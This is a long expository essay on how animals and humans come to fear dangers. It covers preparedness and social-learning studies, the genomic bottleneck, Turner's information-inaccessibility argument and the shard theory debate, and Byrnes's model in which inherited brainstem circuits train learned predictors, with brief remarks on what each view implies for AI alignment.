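### How strong is the human evidence?

In 2018 Fredrik Åhs and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of whether conditioned responses to snakes and spiders fade more slowly than responses to neutral pictures. Only 10 of 27 tests gave a statistically significant result. The reviewers concluded that the effect replicates poorly and that selective publication might explain the early positive results.

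Del Giudice points out in *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness* that counting significant results can mislead, because small studies often miss real effects. If each of 26 studies had a 40% chance of detecting a real effect, about 10 would detect it. After some corrections, Del Giudice counted 11 of 26 that did.

He therefore looked at how the significant p-values were distributed. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect.) If the effect is real, very small values should be more common than values just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. The two should be equally common if researchers have only picked out lucky results. He found that very small values were more common.

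The effect looks small. Del Giudice roughly estimated that it accounts for 3.5% of the variation, or 1.2% without the studies from Öhman's own group. A study would need between 100 and 230 volunteers to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller effect, depending on how consistent each person's responses are, but the median study had 54. Del Giudice concludes that preparedness probably exists but may be too weak to explain phobias, and recommends a large study with its analysis fixed in advance.

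Other findings count more directly against the module. Luck and colleagues, among others, have found that telling volunteers to expect no more shocks reduces their response to snakes too, which weakens the claim that conscious thought has little influence. In a 2008 study by Dubi and colleagues, toddlers learned from their mothers' expressions to avoid a toy flower or mushroom about as well as a toy snake or spider. Human children may lack the monkeys' strong bias, or their mothers' expressions may affect them so strongly that the bias doesn't show.

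### Learning from alarm

Many other animals learn about predators from one another. *Social learning about predators* (Griffin, 2004) reviews examples in fish, birds and mammals, including marsupials. The pattern is similar in each group. An animal at first responds little or not at all to a sight or smell, but avoids it after encountering it together with an alarm signal.

In many fish, the alarm signal is chemical. In 1938 Karl von Frisch discovered that the skin of an injured fish releases substances that alarm other fish. Hall and Suboski (1995), in *Visual and olfactory stimuli in learned release of alarm reactions*, trained zebra danios to show alarm at a red light, which their ancestors had no reason to fear. They then mixed the trained fish with untrained ones and presented the light along with morpholine, a smell the trained fish had also learned to fear. The untrained fish, which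 had never been exposed to the alarm substance, joined in the alarm and still reacted when the researchers tested them on their own.

Danios therefore seem able to learn to fear a much wider range of things than the monkeys can. They need to inherit a reaction to the alarm substance, or to the behaviour of an alarmed fish. Selection might favour such broad learning wherever new predators often appear, since a fish that can learn to fear a red light can also learn to fear a predator its ancestors never met. Fish may still have some bias towards certain cues. Wisenden and Harter found that fathead minnows associated danger with an unfamiliar object more readily if it moved, while its shape made no such difference.

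Birds often mob predators by gathering around them, calling and swooping at them. In 1978, Eberhard Curio and colleagues used mobbing to teach blackbirds that a harmless bird was an enemy. They placed a box between two cages so that one blackbird saw an owl and the other saw an unfamiliar honeyeater. The first bird mobbed the owl. The second saw it mobbing, began to mob the honeyeater, and could later teach a third bird to do the same. The birds also learned to mob a plastic bottle, but less strongly. Blackbirds evidently inherit a reaction to mobbing and perhaps some preference for bird-shaped enemies.

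Companions can also refine a response that an animal already has. Young vervet monkeys give the eagle alarm call at harmless birds and even falling leaves, but experience narrows this rough category as they grow up among adults.

There are good reasons to think that learning to fear predators from others is ordinary Pavlovian conditioning, with a frightened companion in place of a shock. A more frightened companion produces a more frightened observer, much as a stronger shock produces stronger conditioning. In *Socially acquired predator avoidance*, Griffin contrasts the view that animals have one general learning process with the view that evolution has adapted learning to particular problems. She suspects that evolution has adapted this kind of learning, and that animals may learn faster and more durably in species whose alarms reliably signal serious danger. In a species that gives many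 false alarms, an animal that learned from every alarm would soon fear many harmless things.

Griffin also warns that researchers have rarely studied what animals learn from their own encounters with predators. Social learning might seem so important partly because more researchers have looked for it.

### Children and dangerous animals

People can learn about a predator by being told about it, without watching anyone be frightened. Clark Barrett and James Broesch (2012), in *Prepared Social Learning About Dangerous Animals in Children*, tested whether children are especially good at remembering this sort of information. They showed pictures of unfamiliar animals to children in Los Angeles and in Shuar communities in the Ecuadorian Amazon, and told them each animal's name, what it ate and whether it was dangerous. A week later, children in both places remembered which animals were dangerous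 better than they remembered names or diets.

Comparing children's memory for danger with their memory for names is unfair, because there are endless possible names but only two answers to whether an animal is dangerous. Diet is a better comparison because it also has two options, meat or plants. The result suggests that children are biased towards remembering information about danger, and this bias would work for any animal, including one that no human ancestor ever met. It needn't be innate, though, because parents everywhere probably sound more serious when they talk about danger than about what animals eat, and by school age children have had years to notice.

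### Training animals before release

These biases matter to conservationists. *Training Captive-Bred or Translocated Animals to Avoid Predators* (Griffin, Blumstein and Evans, 2000) reports that most attempts to return animals to the wild fail, and that predators are a main cause of the animals' deaths. Captive animals have usually never narrowly escaped a predator or had an experienced companion to learn from.

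Shier and Owings (2007), in *Effects of social learning on predator training and postrelease survival*, trained young captive prairie dogs with a ferret, a rattlesnake, a hawk and, for comparison, a harmless cottontail rabbit. Those trained alongside an experienced adult became warier of the predators than those trained without one, and were more likely to be alive a year after release. Both groups had seen the predators, so the adult's behaviour must have added something beyond the sight of them.

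Training can also work without a companion. Griffin, Evans and Blumstein trained tammar wallabies, small Australian marsupials, by following the appearance of a model fox with a person who tried to catch them in a net. The wallabies became wary of the fox. In 2002 the researchers tried the same procedure with a model goat, and the wallabies did not become wary of it. The captive wallabies had no experience of foxes, and foxes reached Australia only in the nineteenth century, so a bias specific to foxes is unlikely. The wallabies may have inherited a readiness to fear some feature that foxes share with older predators, such as forward-facing eyes. If so, it will be easier to teach animals to fear predators that have that feature than predators that look harmless to them.

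## What a genome can specify about danger

If wallabies inherit a readiness to fear animals with forward-facing eyes, their genes must somehow produce a detector for such eyes. But genes affect behaviour only indirectly, by influencing how cells grow, connect and respond. Some researchers therefore doubt that animals can inherit many detailed fears, either because a genome holds too little information or because it can't link fear to ideas an animal forms during its life.

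### More connections than letters

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, makes the argument from size. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. Each can be one of four letters and so carries 2 bits of information, which gives the genome a capacity of about 6 billion bits, or less than a gigabyte. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least a thousand connections (synapses) each, so some 100 trillion connections in all. Recording where one connection leads means picking out one neuron among 100 billion:

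log₂(100 billion) ≈ 37 bits

100 trillion connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

A full list of the connections between neurons would be about 600,000 times too long to fit in the genome, a factor Zador rounds up to a million. The list leaves out the strength of each connection, and the genome also has to specify the rest of the body.

Very small animals don't have this problem. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that a table of which neurons connect would take at most 90,000 bits, while the worm's genome can hold about 200 million. A worm could in principle inherit its whole wiring diagram, including every response to danger. For humans, even a genome the size of the marbled lungfish's, which is more than 40 times larger than ours, would be about 15,000 times too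 small to list the brain's connections.

Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, concluded in 2022 that people must learn from scratch most of what their brains contain. One commenter objected that a short program can produce far more data than it contains. A program's length instead limits how complex its output can be, because the output's shortest possible description can't be longer than the program itself.

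For example, if a billion neurons sit in a grid and each connects to its four nearest neighbours, listing those 4 billion connections one by one, at 30 bits each, would take 120 billion bits, or 20 times the capacity of the human genome. But the rule that produces them fits in one sentence. So the genome is too small to specify an arbitrary pattern of 100 trillion connections, but its size doesn't rule out an orderly one.

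It also has little bearing on danger in particular, because threat circuits may need very little information. Suppose a brain has 1,000 types of neuron (a made-up number) and a table records which types connect to which. The table would have a million yes-or-no entries and fill about one six-thousandth of the human genome. A few of those entries could link the cells that detect a looming shape to the cells that start an escape.

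The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller answered Pope with an idea from Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, that a genome can leave out whatever the environment reliably provides. A child doesn't need to inherit a full account of gravity, because every child grows up among falling objects. Miller compared this with lungs, which need the gases in air to grow properly, though it would be odd to say they learn their structure from it. The looming response may be similar, since mice needed ordinary light to develop it fully but didn't need to see anything loom like a hawk.

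### The genomic bottleneck

Zador calls the mismatch between genome and brain the "genomic bottleneck". The wiring that natural selection has built into an animal must pass from parent to offspring in compressed form, as rules that development unpacks. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) compares evolution to lossy compression, which can shrink a photograph by discarding fine detail. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) likewise concludes that development must follow orderly rules because the genome has no room for a look-up table.

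In Zador's view, most animal behaviour comes from these inherited rules and not from clever learning. Colts walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. He also cites deer mice, which dig burrows whose length and complexity differ by species. Young fostered by a mother of another species grow up to dig like their biological parents. A genome can evidently specify something more elaborate than a reflex, even if the mice improve with practice.

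The genome's limited capacity might even be useful. A network with many adjustable connections can overfit, meaning that it fits chance details of its training examples and then fails on new ones. A genome is too small to store the chance details of one ancestor's life, so it may keep mainly the rules that worked in many lives.

Shuvaev and colleagues tested this with artificial neural networks. They gave each neuron in a large network a label made of ones and zeros, a little like the molecular tags on real neurons. A much smaller network, standing in for the genome, took the labels of two neurons and produced the strength of the connection between them. They ran it on every pair of neurons to generate all the connections in the large network.

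To find a good "genome", they trained the large network briefly on a task, adjusted the small network to approximate the trained connections, and used it to generate a new large network. For handwritten digits, they repeated this cycle 500 times. They then measured the accuracy of a newly generated network before it had any training of its own. Guessing among the ten digits would give 10% accuracy.

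| Task | Compression | Correct before training | Correct for an ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small photographs (cars, cats and so on) | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Shuffling the generated connections for the digit task reduced accuracy to chance, so the small network had captured their arrangement as well as their typical strengths. In the video game BeamRider, a network compressed about 3,500-fold played almost as well on its first attempts as a fully trained one.

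The results on overfitting were mixed. A simulated cheetah that learned to run without compression often tumbled on its head or slid on its back. With 4.9-fold compression, it ran normally from the first episode and adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by 50%. But a "genome" trained on digits was slightly worse than a random start for learning to recognise clothing. One trained on photographs helped with house numbers, mainly through the network's early layers, but the last two layers slowed learning.

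Compression made networks start at a higher level on the photographs, but they then learned no faster than other networks. This is more like the mouse's ready-made escape than the monkey's quick learning about snakes.

Shuvaev and colleagues call their method biologically unrealistic because it writes what a network has learned back into its genome. Their compression also falls far short of 600,000-fold. They argue that larger networks could be compressed more, since the length of each label grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) has since applied the approach to modular networks.

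A more important limit for inherited fear is that real brains have no neuron set aside for "death". The digit network, by contrast, has ten output neurons, one for each digit, and the researchers fixed their labels in advance. The artificial genome could therefore wire up a detector for sevens, because the neuron for "seven" was already at a known place.

### Why a genome might not reach the concept of death

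Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, made this the centre of an argument in 2022. He called the obstacle information inaccessibility. In steps, his argument is:

1. People learn the concept of death, and the neurons that come to represent it are probably in the cortex.
2. The cortex probably starts out with random connections, so nobody could predict before birth which neurons these will be.
3. To build a circuit that detects thoughts about death, a genome would have to connect it to those neurons.
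4. So a genome can't make people afraid of death by building a circuit that notices when they think about it and then frightens them.

Turner reached this view by thinking about artificial intelligence. Engineers who want an AI to value trees can't write a program before training that looks inside the trained network, counts the trees in its model of the world and rewards it accordingly, because they don't yet know which parts of the network will represent trees. He thinks a genome has the same problem with a brain's thoughts about death, one's family, seeking power and being cheated.

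None of this applies to the looming disc, because the ganglion cells in the eye develop in predictable places and respond to light in predictable ways. Inherited rules can therefore connect them to an escape circuit before the mouse has seen anything. Turner accepts that such circuits can exist, and gives the example of an inherited detector for cute faces that takes input from the retina.

Death has no comparable visual pattern. A doctor's letter, a stopped clock in a film and an empty chair can all bring death to mind, but they look nothing alike, and a young child might see all three without thinking of death. "Predator" is an intermediate case. Many predators share features that an eye can detect, such as a sudden rush, but an animal can also learn that a motionless crocodile is a predator.

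A genome might get around this obstacle if concepts form at predictable positions relative to one another, because it could then specify a location. Turner replies that people blind from birth develop a very different layout of functional brain areas. A circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would presumably miss it in their brains, yet blind people care about others as much as anyone. One commenter doubted that this settles the matter, since nobody knows how differences in brain layout affect what the brain computes.

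Another commenter suggested that an inherited circuit could find a concept by example. It might hold rough samples of trees, wait until the brain had developed, and then connect to the neurons that responded most to them. This seems possible for predators, because the inherited looming detector could supply the examples. Death is harder, because a living animal has no examples of its own death. The commenter proposed specifying death through related ideas, such as serious illness, dreamless sleep and the loss of power over events. Turner thought many of these were inaccessible too.

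He first put the chance that genomes reach several such concepts at about 4%, then raised it to 8% after talking with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He later lowered it to 3%, partly because of Lehrman's criticism of early instinct research. Lehrman had pointed to Kuo's work, which traced the pecking of newly hatched chicks to movements they made inside the egg. Kuo's finding is a good reason to suspect that reliable behaviour develops in roundabout ways, but a weaker reason to think that genomes can't control the result, because nearly all chicks end up pecking.

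### What would follow for AI

Turner thinks that at least one of three things must be true:

- Designers can overcome information inaccessibility in AI, and the human genome has already overcome it in people.
- The genome overcomes it by some means that AI designers can't copy.
- The genome can't directly reach the great majority of interesting human concepts and thoughts.

Turner thought the first or third possibility would be enormous news for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. If the first is true, there is a working method for tying motives to learned concepts, and researchers could look for it in the brain. If the third is true, which he thought most likely, people come to care about their families without any inherited circuit that detects thoughts about them. In that case, simple reward signals and ordinary experience are enough to produce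 this care, and designers might get an AI to form good values in a similar way without first decoding its concepts.

The second possibility would be much less useful. Natural selection acted on variants in huge numbers of animals over millions of years, but designers of a powerful AI may not get many attempts. It also didn't have to work every time. Most people care about others but some don't, and a failure rate that a species can tolerate might be far too high for an AI.

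More than one of these options can be true. The genome could be able to access pain but not death, and it might access some concepts between the two through a mechanism that only works in brains.

### Miller's spiders

In October 2022, Miller wrote a long criticism of shard theory, which Turner and Pope had developed. The theory holds that human values are learned tendencies that become active in particular situations, and that they grow out of fairly simple inherited reward circuits. Miller thought this brought back the blank slate, the view that the mind starts out nearly empty.

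Miller argued that a genome never needs to scan an adult brain. A genetic variant that slightly changes development spreads if the resulting animal survives and breeds better. If evolution did require a scan, he wrote, hearts, spines and retinas could not have evolved either.

Jumping spiders have secondary eyes that face backwards and, according to Miller, detect predators approaching from behind. Many prey animals have eyes on the sides of their heads, which gives them a wider view, and pupils suited to scanning the horizon. He thinks these features build a fear of death into the body. Morehouse (2020) supports the general point about spiders, describing how eye arrangement varies between families and suits the way each lives. That doesn't establish that the rear-facing eyes evolved only to detect predators, since prey and mates can also approach from behind.

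Miller is right about natural selection, but his examples don't answer Turner's argument. Turner's difficulty is that the concept of death, unlike a heart or retina, doesn't grow at a predictable place in the embryo. The function of a spider's rear-facing eye is to help it avoid being killed, but the spider can do this by responding to movement behind it, without any idea of death. The example is therefore consistent with Turner's view that genomes work through the senses.

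*The Genomic Code* (2024) describes how both can be right. It treats genes and their interactions as a network whose settings natural selection adjusts, but only through their eventual effects on whole animals. Selection can therefore favour animals that avoid death even if no gene refers to death. This doesn't explain how those animals' brains produce the avoidance.

### The replies

Turner agreed that evolution had made people afraid in situations where they were likely to die, but denied that a genome could build a circuit that is active only when someone thinks about death. Pope compared this limit on genomes to the way chemistry limits how a cell can work. Since cells do work, biologists use the chemical facts to find out how.

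Steven Byrnes, a researcher whose account of the brain had strongly influenced shard theory, described what a direct genetic link between the concept of death and fear would require. The genome would have to make the same neurons in the temporal lobe represent death in everyone, and connect those neurons to the brain regions that produce fear. He found this implausible, partly because people have such different ideas of death and young children have none. He didn't think people were born with a specific fear of death, but allowed that genes could create one indirectly, with the help of learning.

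Byrnes also clarified that he thinks only the fine local connections in the cortex start out random, and that its large-scale wiring is mostly or entirely innate. Genes can therefore bias particular areas towards learning particular patterns, as the design of a convolutional network does. His view is less of a blank slate than Miller supposed, but people still have to learn the concepts themselves.

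Miller was not persuaded, pointing out that nobody can yet explain how genes build a finger, and that people's failure to imagine how a genome could code for a fear of death is no evidence that it can't. This is a fair warning about confident claims of impossibility. But Turner had offered a specific obstacle, that concepts form at unpredictable places in the cortex, and he replied that if there were simpler ways to make an organism fear death, evolution would probably have used them. Only experiments can show whether concepts do form this way.

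Miller also cited evidence that many human values are heritable. Pope accepted this and guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait. But heritability is weak evidence for either side, because genes that make pain slightly worse for some people could make them more anxious about death without specifying anything about death.

### What was left to disagree about

By the end, Turner thought that he and Miller mostly agreed, and Miller attributed much of the dispute to their different starting points. Miller begins with the problem an adaptation solves and what an animal must do about it, while Turner and Pope ask how genes could build the machinery. Both sides accept that selection has shaped animals to avoid being killed, and that genes do this through development in a normal environment, without any scan of the adult brain.

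They still disagreed about whether the machinery limits what can evolve. Miller thought it hardly does, because animals reliably respond to predators, mates, offspring and other things that matter for survival and reproduction. Turner answered that people would see the same successes even if there were limits, because they rarely notice an adaptation that never evolved. He imagined frogs that learn to predict a deadly undercurrent with no consistent sensory sign. Selection might be unable to make them avoid the undercurrent itself, but it could make them avoid the kind of water where it occurs. Biologists would see a well-adapted frog and might never notice that it lacked the more specific aversion.

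The frog is hypothetical, but a real case would be informative. Rats' lack of an innate fear of owl calls isn't a good test, because the calls are a poor warning of attack anyway. A better test would use dangers that animals clearly learn to recognise, that have killed them for many generations, and whose instances share no sensory cue. If animals often had innate fears of such dangers, that would be strong evidence against Turner's position.

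Another commenter suggested looking at genes instead. If a genetic variant changed how its carriers thought about one abstract matter, such as power, and had no other visible effect, then the genome would have fine control over concepts by some mechanism. Pope replied that the mechanism still matters because AI researchers hope to copy it. In practice, it would be hard to show that the variant had no other effect.

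### Learning to fear death from other people

Jacob Cannell, another participant, gave learning an even larger role than Turner did. His universal learning hypothesis holds that people learn all the significant procedures of the mind. They inherit the learning and reward machinery, along with a rough layout of the brain and a small library of simple circuits. Part of his case is that the cortex has much the same structure throughout. Zador also notes that the visual and auditory cortices have similar wiring, but he takes this as a sign of a good inherited plan that evolution could reuse.

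Cannell thinks people learn about death from their culture and find it terrifying as soon as they understand it. In his view, their main drive is for empowerment, the ability to act and affect what happens, which death ends. The fear follows from this drive, so no gene has to attach it to the concept of death.

Miller objected that thousands of other vertebrate species avoid accidents, starvation and predators, and respond to them with surges of stress hormones such as cortisol and adrenaline. He argued that these species can't have learned this from human culture, and that it would be strange if humans alone had lost it. Cannell answered that he meant only the conscious concept of death. He accepted that people probably have innate fears of a few common causes of early death, such as heights, and that disgust protects them from contamination. But he pointed out that human infants show so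 little fear of most dangers that adults have to watch them constantly.

Here too, Miller and Cannell were mostly explaining different things. Miller was describing what bodies and brains do to keep animals alive, which includes a mouse running from a disc, whether or not the mouse has any idea of dying. Cannell was proposing a mechanism for a fear that perhaps only humans have, so his mechanism could be right even if every other animal's fears were innate.

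Cannell's account has its own difficulty. If empowerment is an inherited drive, the brain needs some way to measure how much an animal can do, and no sense organ detects that directly. The ability to act seems almost as abstract as death, so it might be as hard to encode a reward for it in a genome. A more modest version avoids this problem by relying on ordinary drives. Someone who wants food and company can work out that dying would end both, and an animal that reasoned the same way would avoid predators.

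## How inherited circuits can train a learning brain

Many people shudder at the word "spider" as well as at the animal. If Turner is right, no gene can connect that word to fear in advance, because nobody can predict which neurons will come to represent it. Steven Byrnes accepts this, but proposes that an inherited circuit reacts to a crude visual cue and the rest of the brain learns what tends to come before the reaction.

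### Two subsystems

Byrnes explains his account in a series of online posts on AI with brain-like algorithms, most of which he last revised in January 2026. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. It includes the cortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala, the cerebellum at the back of the brain, and the striatum, a region below the cortex that helps select actions. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus, which regulates hunger, thirst and body temperature, and the brainstem, which contains the superior colliculus and periaqueductal grey.

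The learning subsystem learns from scratch. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, the second post in the series, Byrnes compares it to an empty flash drive, which is useless until someone stores something on it. The subsystem still inherits its large-scale wiring, learning algorithms and settings such as learning rates. Even a cortex with 50,000 different learning algorithms would count as learning from scratch, provided its first outputs helped the animal no more often than chance.

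A system can also learn from scratch without learning about the outside world. Byrnes imagines a bird that inherits a circuit for judging birdsong but no instructions for producing it. The bird would have to practise until its song met the inherited standard. A learning algorithm would produce the song, but the song could still be innate because every bird of the species would reliably end up singing it.

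Byrnes compares the steering subsystem to the part of a tax program that contains the tax rules. Some of the subsystem's rules produce behaviour directly, and others send rewards and teaching signals to the learning subsystem. In his simplified example, a squirrel and a person have similar learning algorithms, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts in autumn, while the person's brainstem rewards high social status.

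### Why the brain has two visual systems

Signals from the eyes reach both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus. Taste and smell also have separate pathways to the two subsystems. The neuroscientist David Linden considers this duplication a sign of clumsy design by evolution. Byrnes thinks it's necessary and says he would build two sensory systems into an artificial mind as well.

His reason is a version of information inaccessibility. The visual cortex may or may not learn a pattern for dark shapes growing overhead, so an inherited escape response needs a separate detector that develops in a known place and whose output keeps the same meaning throughout life. But such a detector can't recognise debt or soy sauce, so the animal also needs the system that learns.

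A response that must work the first time also has to bypass the learning subsystem, whose outputs are useless at first. Byrnes therefore places the mouse's looming detector and escape circuit entirely in the steering subsystem. This fits the experiments by Mederos and colleagues, in which silencing higher visual areas of the cortex did not stop untrained mice from fleeing the disc.

Much simpler animals may have the same arrangement. In fruit flies, smells reach both the mushroom body, a centre for learning, and the lateral horn, which Byrnes assigns to the steering side. A 2010 study of the roundworm *C. elegans* also found two pathways for smell, one for learning and one for innate responses. Byrnes is unsure whether the worm's learning pathway learns from scratch.

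### From a scuttling shape to the thought of a spider

Byrnes developed the spider example in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint mainly about feelings such as compassion. The example begins with an inherited detector. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who has taken up Byrnes's theory, describes a possible trigger in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. Something small, dark and high in contrast suddenly moves fast towards the body, and the person flinches. Because the detector responds only to simple patterns of shape and motion, it also fires at centipedes and harmless spiders, and can miss a venomous spider that sits still.

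The second part is a learned predictor, a small group of neurons that Byrnes thinks could be in the amygdala. He explains in *The short-term predictor* that it receives many signals from the rest of the brain, most of them irrelevant, and a teaching signal whenever the startle happens. In the simplest version, it strengthens the connections to its output from inputs that tended to be active about 0.3 seconds before the startle. After a few encounters with spiders, it starts to fire before the startle happens.

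This is supervised learning, in which a learner finds out what its output should have been. Trial and error is slower, because a reward signal indicates only how well things went. The inherited circuit can be much simpler than the predictor it trains, because it only has to supply the right answer afterwards.

Suppose that the predictor has had plenty of training. The table compares it with the inherited detector.

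| What happens | Inherited detector | Predictor before training | Predictor after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spider scuttles across the wall | Fires | No useful output | Fires |
| A spider sits still in its web | Silent | No useful output | Fires |
| Someone says "there's a spider behind you" | Silent | No useful output | Fires |
| The person thinks about a cellar full of webs | Silent | No useful output | Fires, perhaps weakly |

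The last two rows need explaining. Patel asked how the brain could learn to fear a spoken warning if the teaching signal had never followed one. Marblestone answered that the predictor's inputs come from the person's learned model of the world, where both the sight of a spider and the word "spider" activate neurons that represent spiders. Once the predictor responds to those neurons, anything that activates them can trigger it, including a book about spiders.

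The prediction can then trigger the startle. In what Byrnes calls defer-to-predictor mode, the steering subsystem treats the prediction as correct and starts the bodily reaction. At other times it overrides the prediction with its own sensory input.

Whether the steering subsystem defers to the predictor or overrides it affects how long a fear lasts, as the rule from the conditioning example shows. Suppose the prediction is 87.5 units of startle and the learning rate is 0.5. If the steering subsystem defers, the teaching signal is also 87.5, so the prediction doesn't change. If it overrides the predictor with a value of 0, the prediction falls to about 44. On this account, a person could think about spiders a hundred times, with no harm following, and stay just as afraid if the steering subsystem deferred each time.

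The predictor also has to learn from the right thoughts. If someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider runs past, a predictor without some safeguard would connect the startle with Taylor Swift. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes that the detector also triggers a shift of attention, which replaces the daydream with thoughts about the spider, and that this predictor learns only while the person is attending to what they see. He is very confident about the detector and the predictor, but somewhat less confident about this part.

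### How a prediction changes a plan

Byrnes thinks the brain has hundreds or thousands of these predictors, which he calls thought assessors, each trained on a different signal from the steering subsystem. One might predict a sweet taste and another tears, while one predicts how good or bad the current thought will be overall. The steering subsystem uses their outputs to score the thought, which lasts and can guide behaviour if the score is good. If the score is bad, another thought replaces it.

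Suppose someone plans to fetch a box from the cellar. The plan brings cobwebs to mind and the spider predictor fires, which makes the plan less attractive, so the person puts it off. No spider appeared and the inherited detector did not fire, but the detector still influenced the decision through the predictor it had trained.

Johnson and Redish's 2007 recordings from rats suggest that animals do consider plans one after another. When a rat paused at a fork in a maze, neurons in its hippocampus represented first one path and then the other. The recordings don't show that inherited circuits score the options, which is the more unusual part of Byrnes's theory.

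The score can also change with the animal's needs. Byrnes cites an experiment in which animals learned that a cue predicted an unpleasantly salty taste. When they later ran short of salt, they treated the cue as promising. He suggests that one predictor still predicted something bad while another predicted salt, and the steering subsystem gave priority to the salt prediction because the body needed salt.

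### How much control this gives the genome

In Byrnes's account, learning connects a concept's neurons to the fear response after the concept has formed, so the genome doesn't have to locate those neurons. It only has to specify where the startle circuit and the predictor develop, and give the predictor access to a wide range of signals. This resembles the earlier suggestion that an inherited circuit could find the concept of a tree by example.

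Earlier work gives some reason to think a crude cue can teach a richer concept. In Asterisk magazine, Marblestone describes a computer model of infant vision by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012). The model began with a detector for events in which one thing moves another, and used those events to learn what hands look like. It then combined what it had learned about hands with an innate face detector to learn where people are looking, since people tend to look at what their hands are doing.

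The genome would still have only loose control over what the brain learns to fear, because the predictor learns about whatever comes before the startle. If a girl's brother keeps dropping rubber spiders down her neck, she might start to flinch at him. The method also works only if an inherited detector fires often enough when the threat is present. It could teach a fear of spiders, cliffs or growling dogs, but it could not directly teach a person to fear their own death, which gives the predictor no examples to learn from.

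### Many teaching signals

Marblestone had reached a related view by 2016. AI researchers usually prefer to train a neural network with a mathematically simple cost function, a measure of how badly the network is doing, such as how poorly it predicted the next word. Marblestone thinks the brain has many specific cost functions that train different areas and become active at different stages of development. Evolution could have used them to build a curriculum.

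According to a piece in Asterisk, a direct reward for survival would come too late to teach anything, so inherited circuits have to reward steps along the way. One such step is play, which lets young animals practise fighting and fleeing before they need to.

Having many teaching signals would also help explain why Garcia's rats connected sweet water with illness and bright, noisy water with shock. Separate predictors for nausea and pain would produce this pattern if the nausea predictor received mostly tastes and the pain predictor received mostly sights and sounds. With a single signal for "bad", a rat should learn about tastes and lights in the same way whatever the bad event was. This wiring is a guess, but it shows how the layout of a learning system could produce prepared learning without any inherited knowledge of particular dangers.

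There is some evidence for specialised signals in animals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to whether a note comes closer to the tutor's song. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. The bird's reward therefore depends on its memory of the tutor's song and its social situation, as well as the sound it makes. Marblestone takes this as a sign that real reward signals can be as complex as Byrnes's theory requires.

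### Counting cell types

If the steering subsystem contains hundreds of separate rules and the learning subsystem contains a few algorithms repeated many times, they should be built differently. Chen and Macosko (2026) argue in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* that they are. Their preprint, posted in February and not yet peer-reviewed, draws on recent atlases of the mouse brain, which sorted millions of cells into thousands of types by their active genes.

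In the atlases, cell types are most diverse deep in the brain, including in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons but relatively few types, and different areas of the cortex contain largely the same ones. Many researchers had expected the cortex to have the most types, and one estimate put the number there as high as 1,000.

Chen and Macosko describe the relation between neurons and types as a power law:

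number of types = c × (number of neurons)ᵃ

Here *c* is a constant, and the exponent *a* determines how quickly the number of types increases with the number of neurons. The reported exponent is below 1 for the learning subsystem and above 1 for the steering subsystem. With made-up values of 0.2 and 1.2, a region with ten times as many neurons as another would have about 1.6 times as many types in the learning subsystem and about 16 times as many in the steering subsystem.

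Copying existing cell types is also an easy way to enlarge a brain, because it needs little new information in the genome. Chen and Macosko suggest that this is how the cortex of human ancestors doubled in size relative to the chimpanzee's in about six million years. By contrast, swallowing requires a circuit that activates dozens of muscles in order while keeping food out of the airway. That circuit would not work for hunger or escape, so each new behaviour may need new cell types.

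The pattern supports the idea that evolution has put much of its specific design into the hypothalamus and brainstem. It doesn't show that those regions train the cortex, because swallowing, breathing and sleep might require many cell types even if the steering subsystem never sent a teaching signal. The small number of cell types in the cortex also doesn't show that its connections start out random, since genes could wire a few types of neuron together in an elaborate way.

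Activating particular cells provides more direct evidence of inherited drives. In rodents, stimulating specific groups of cells in these deep regions can produce thirst, itching, nausea and a desperate need for air. Electrically stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus has produced despair and shame in people. The results connect motivation to these regions but don't show how the cortex learns from them.

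The preprint isn't fully independent support for Byrnes either. Chen and Macosko thank him for inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and helping with the writing. Marblestone cites an earlier mouse atlas by Chen and colleagues as evidence for the theory, so his essay and the preprint draw partly on the same work.

### Does the cortex really start from scratch?

One commenter on *The short-term predictor* suggested that genes might set some of a predictor's connections in advance, so that it works crudely at birth and improves with experience. The commenter cited the Virginia opossum, which is born after less than two weeks in the womb, climbs to its mother's pouch and finds one of her 13 teats. The newborn has had little time to learn this, and the commenter doubted that the hypothalamus and brainstem could control this behavior alone.

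Byrnes replied that a newborn might follow a smell and turn at random when it met an obstacle. He also cited a 1982 study in which infant rats suckled apparently normally after surgeons removed their cortex. This is suggestive, though the rats still had other parts of the learning subsystem. He conceded that some predictor neurons in fruit flies seem to receive signals that have not passed through the usual randomising stage, so these neurons could do slightly better than chance from birth.

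Byrnes would bet against such a head start in people, and thinks it would change little even if it existed. For the spider, he seems right that it would change little, because a predictor with a head start would still need a teaching signal to improve. But if genes can fix the meaning of some neurons in the cortex, they could also connect a few responses to those neurons, which would weaken the argument for separate sensory systems. Byrnes answers that genes still couldn't rely on what any particular neuron would mean after years of learning.

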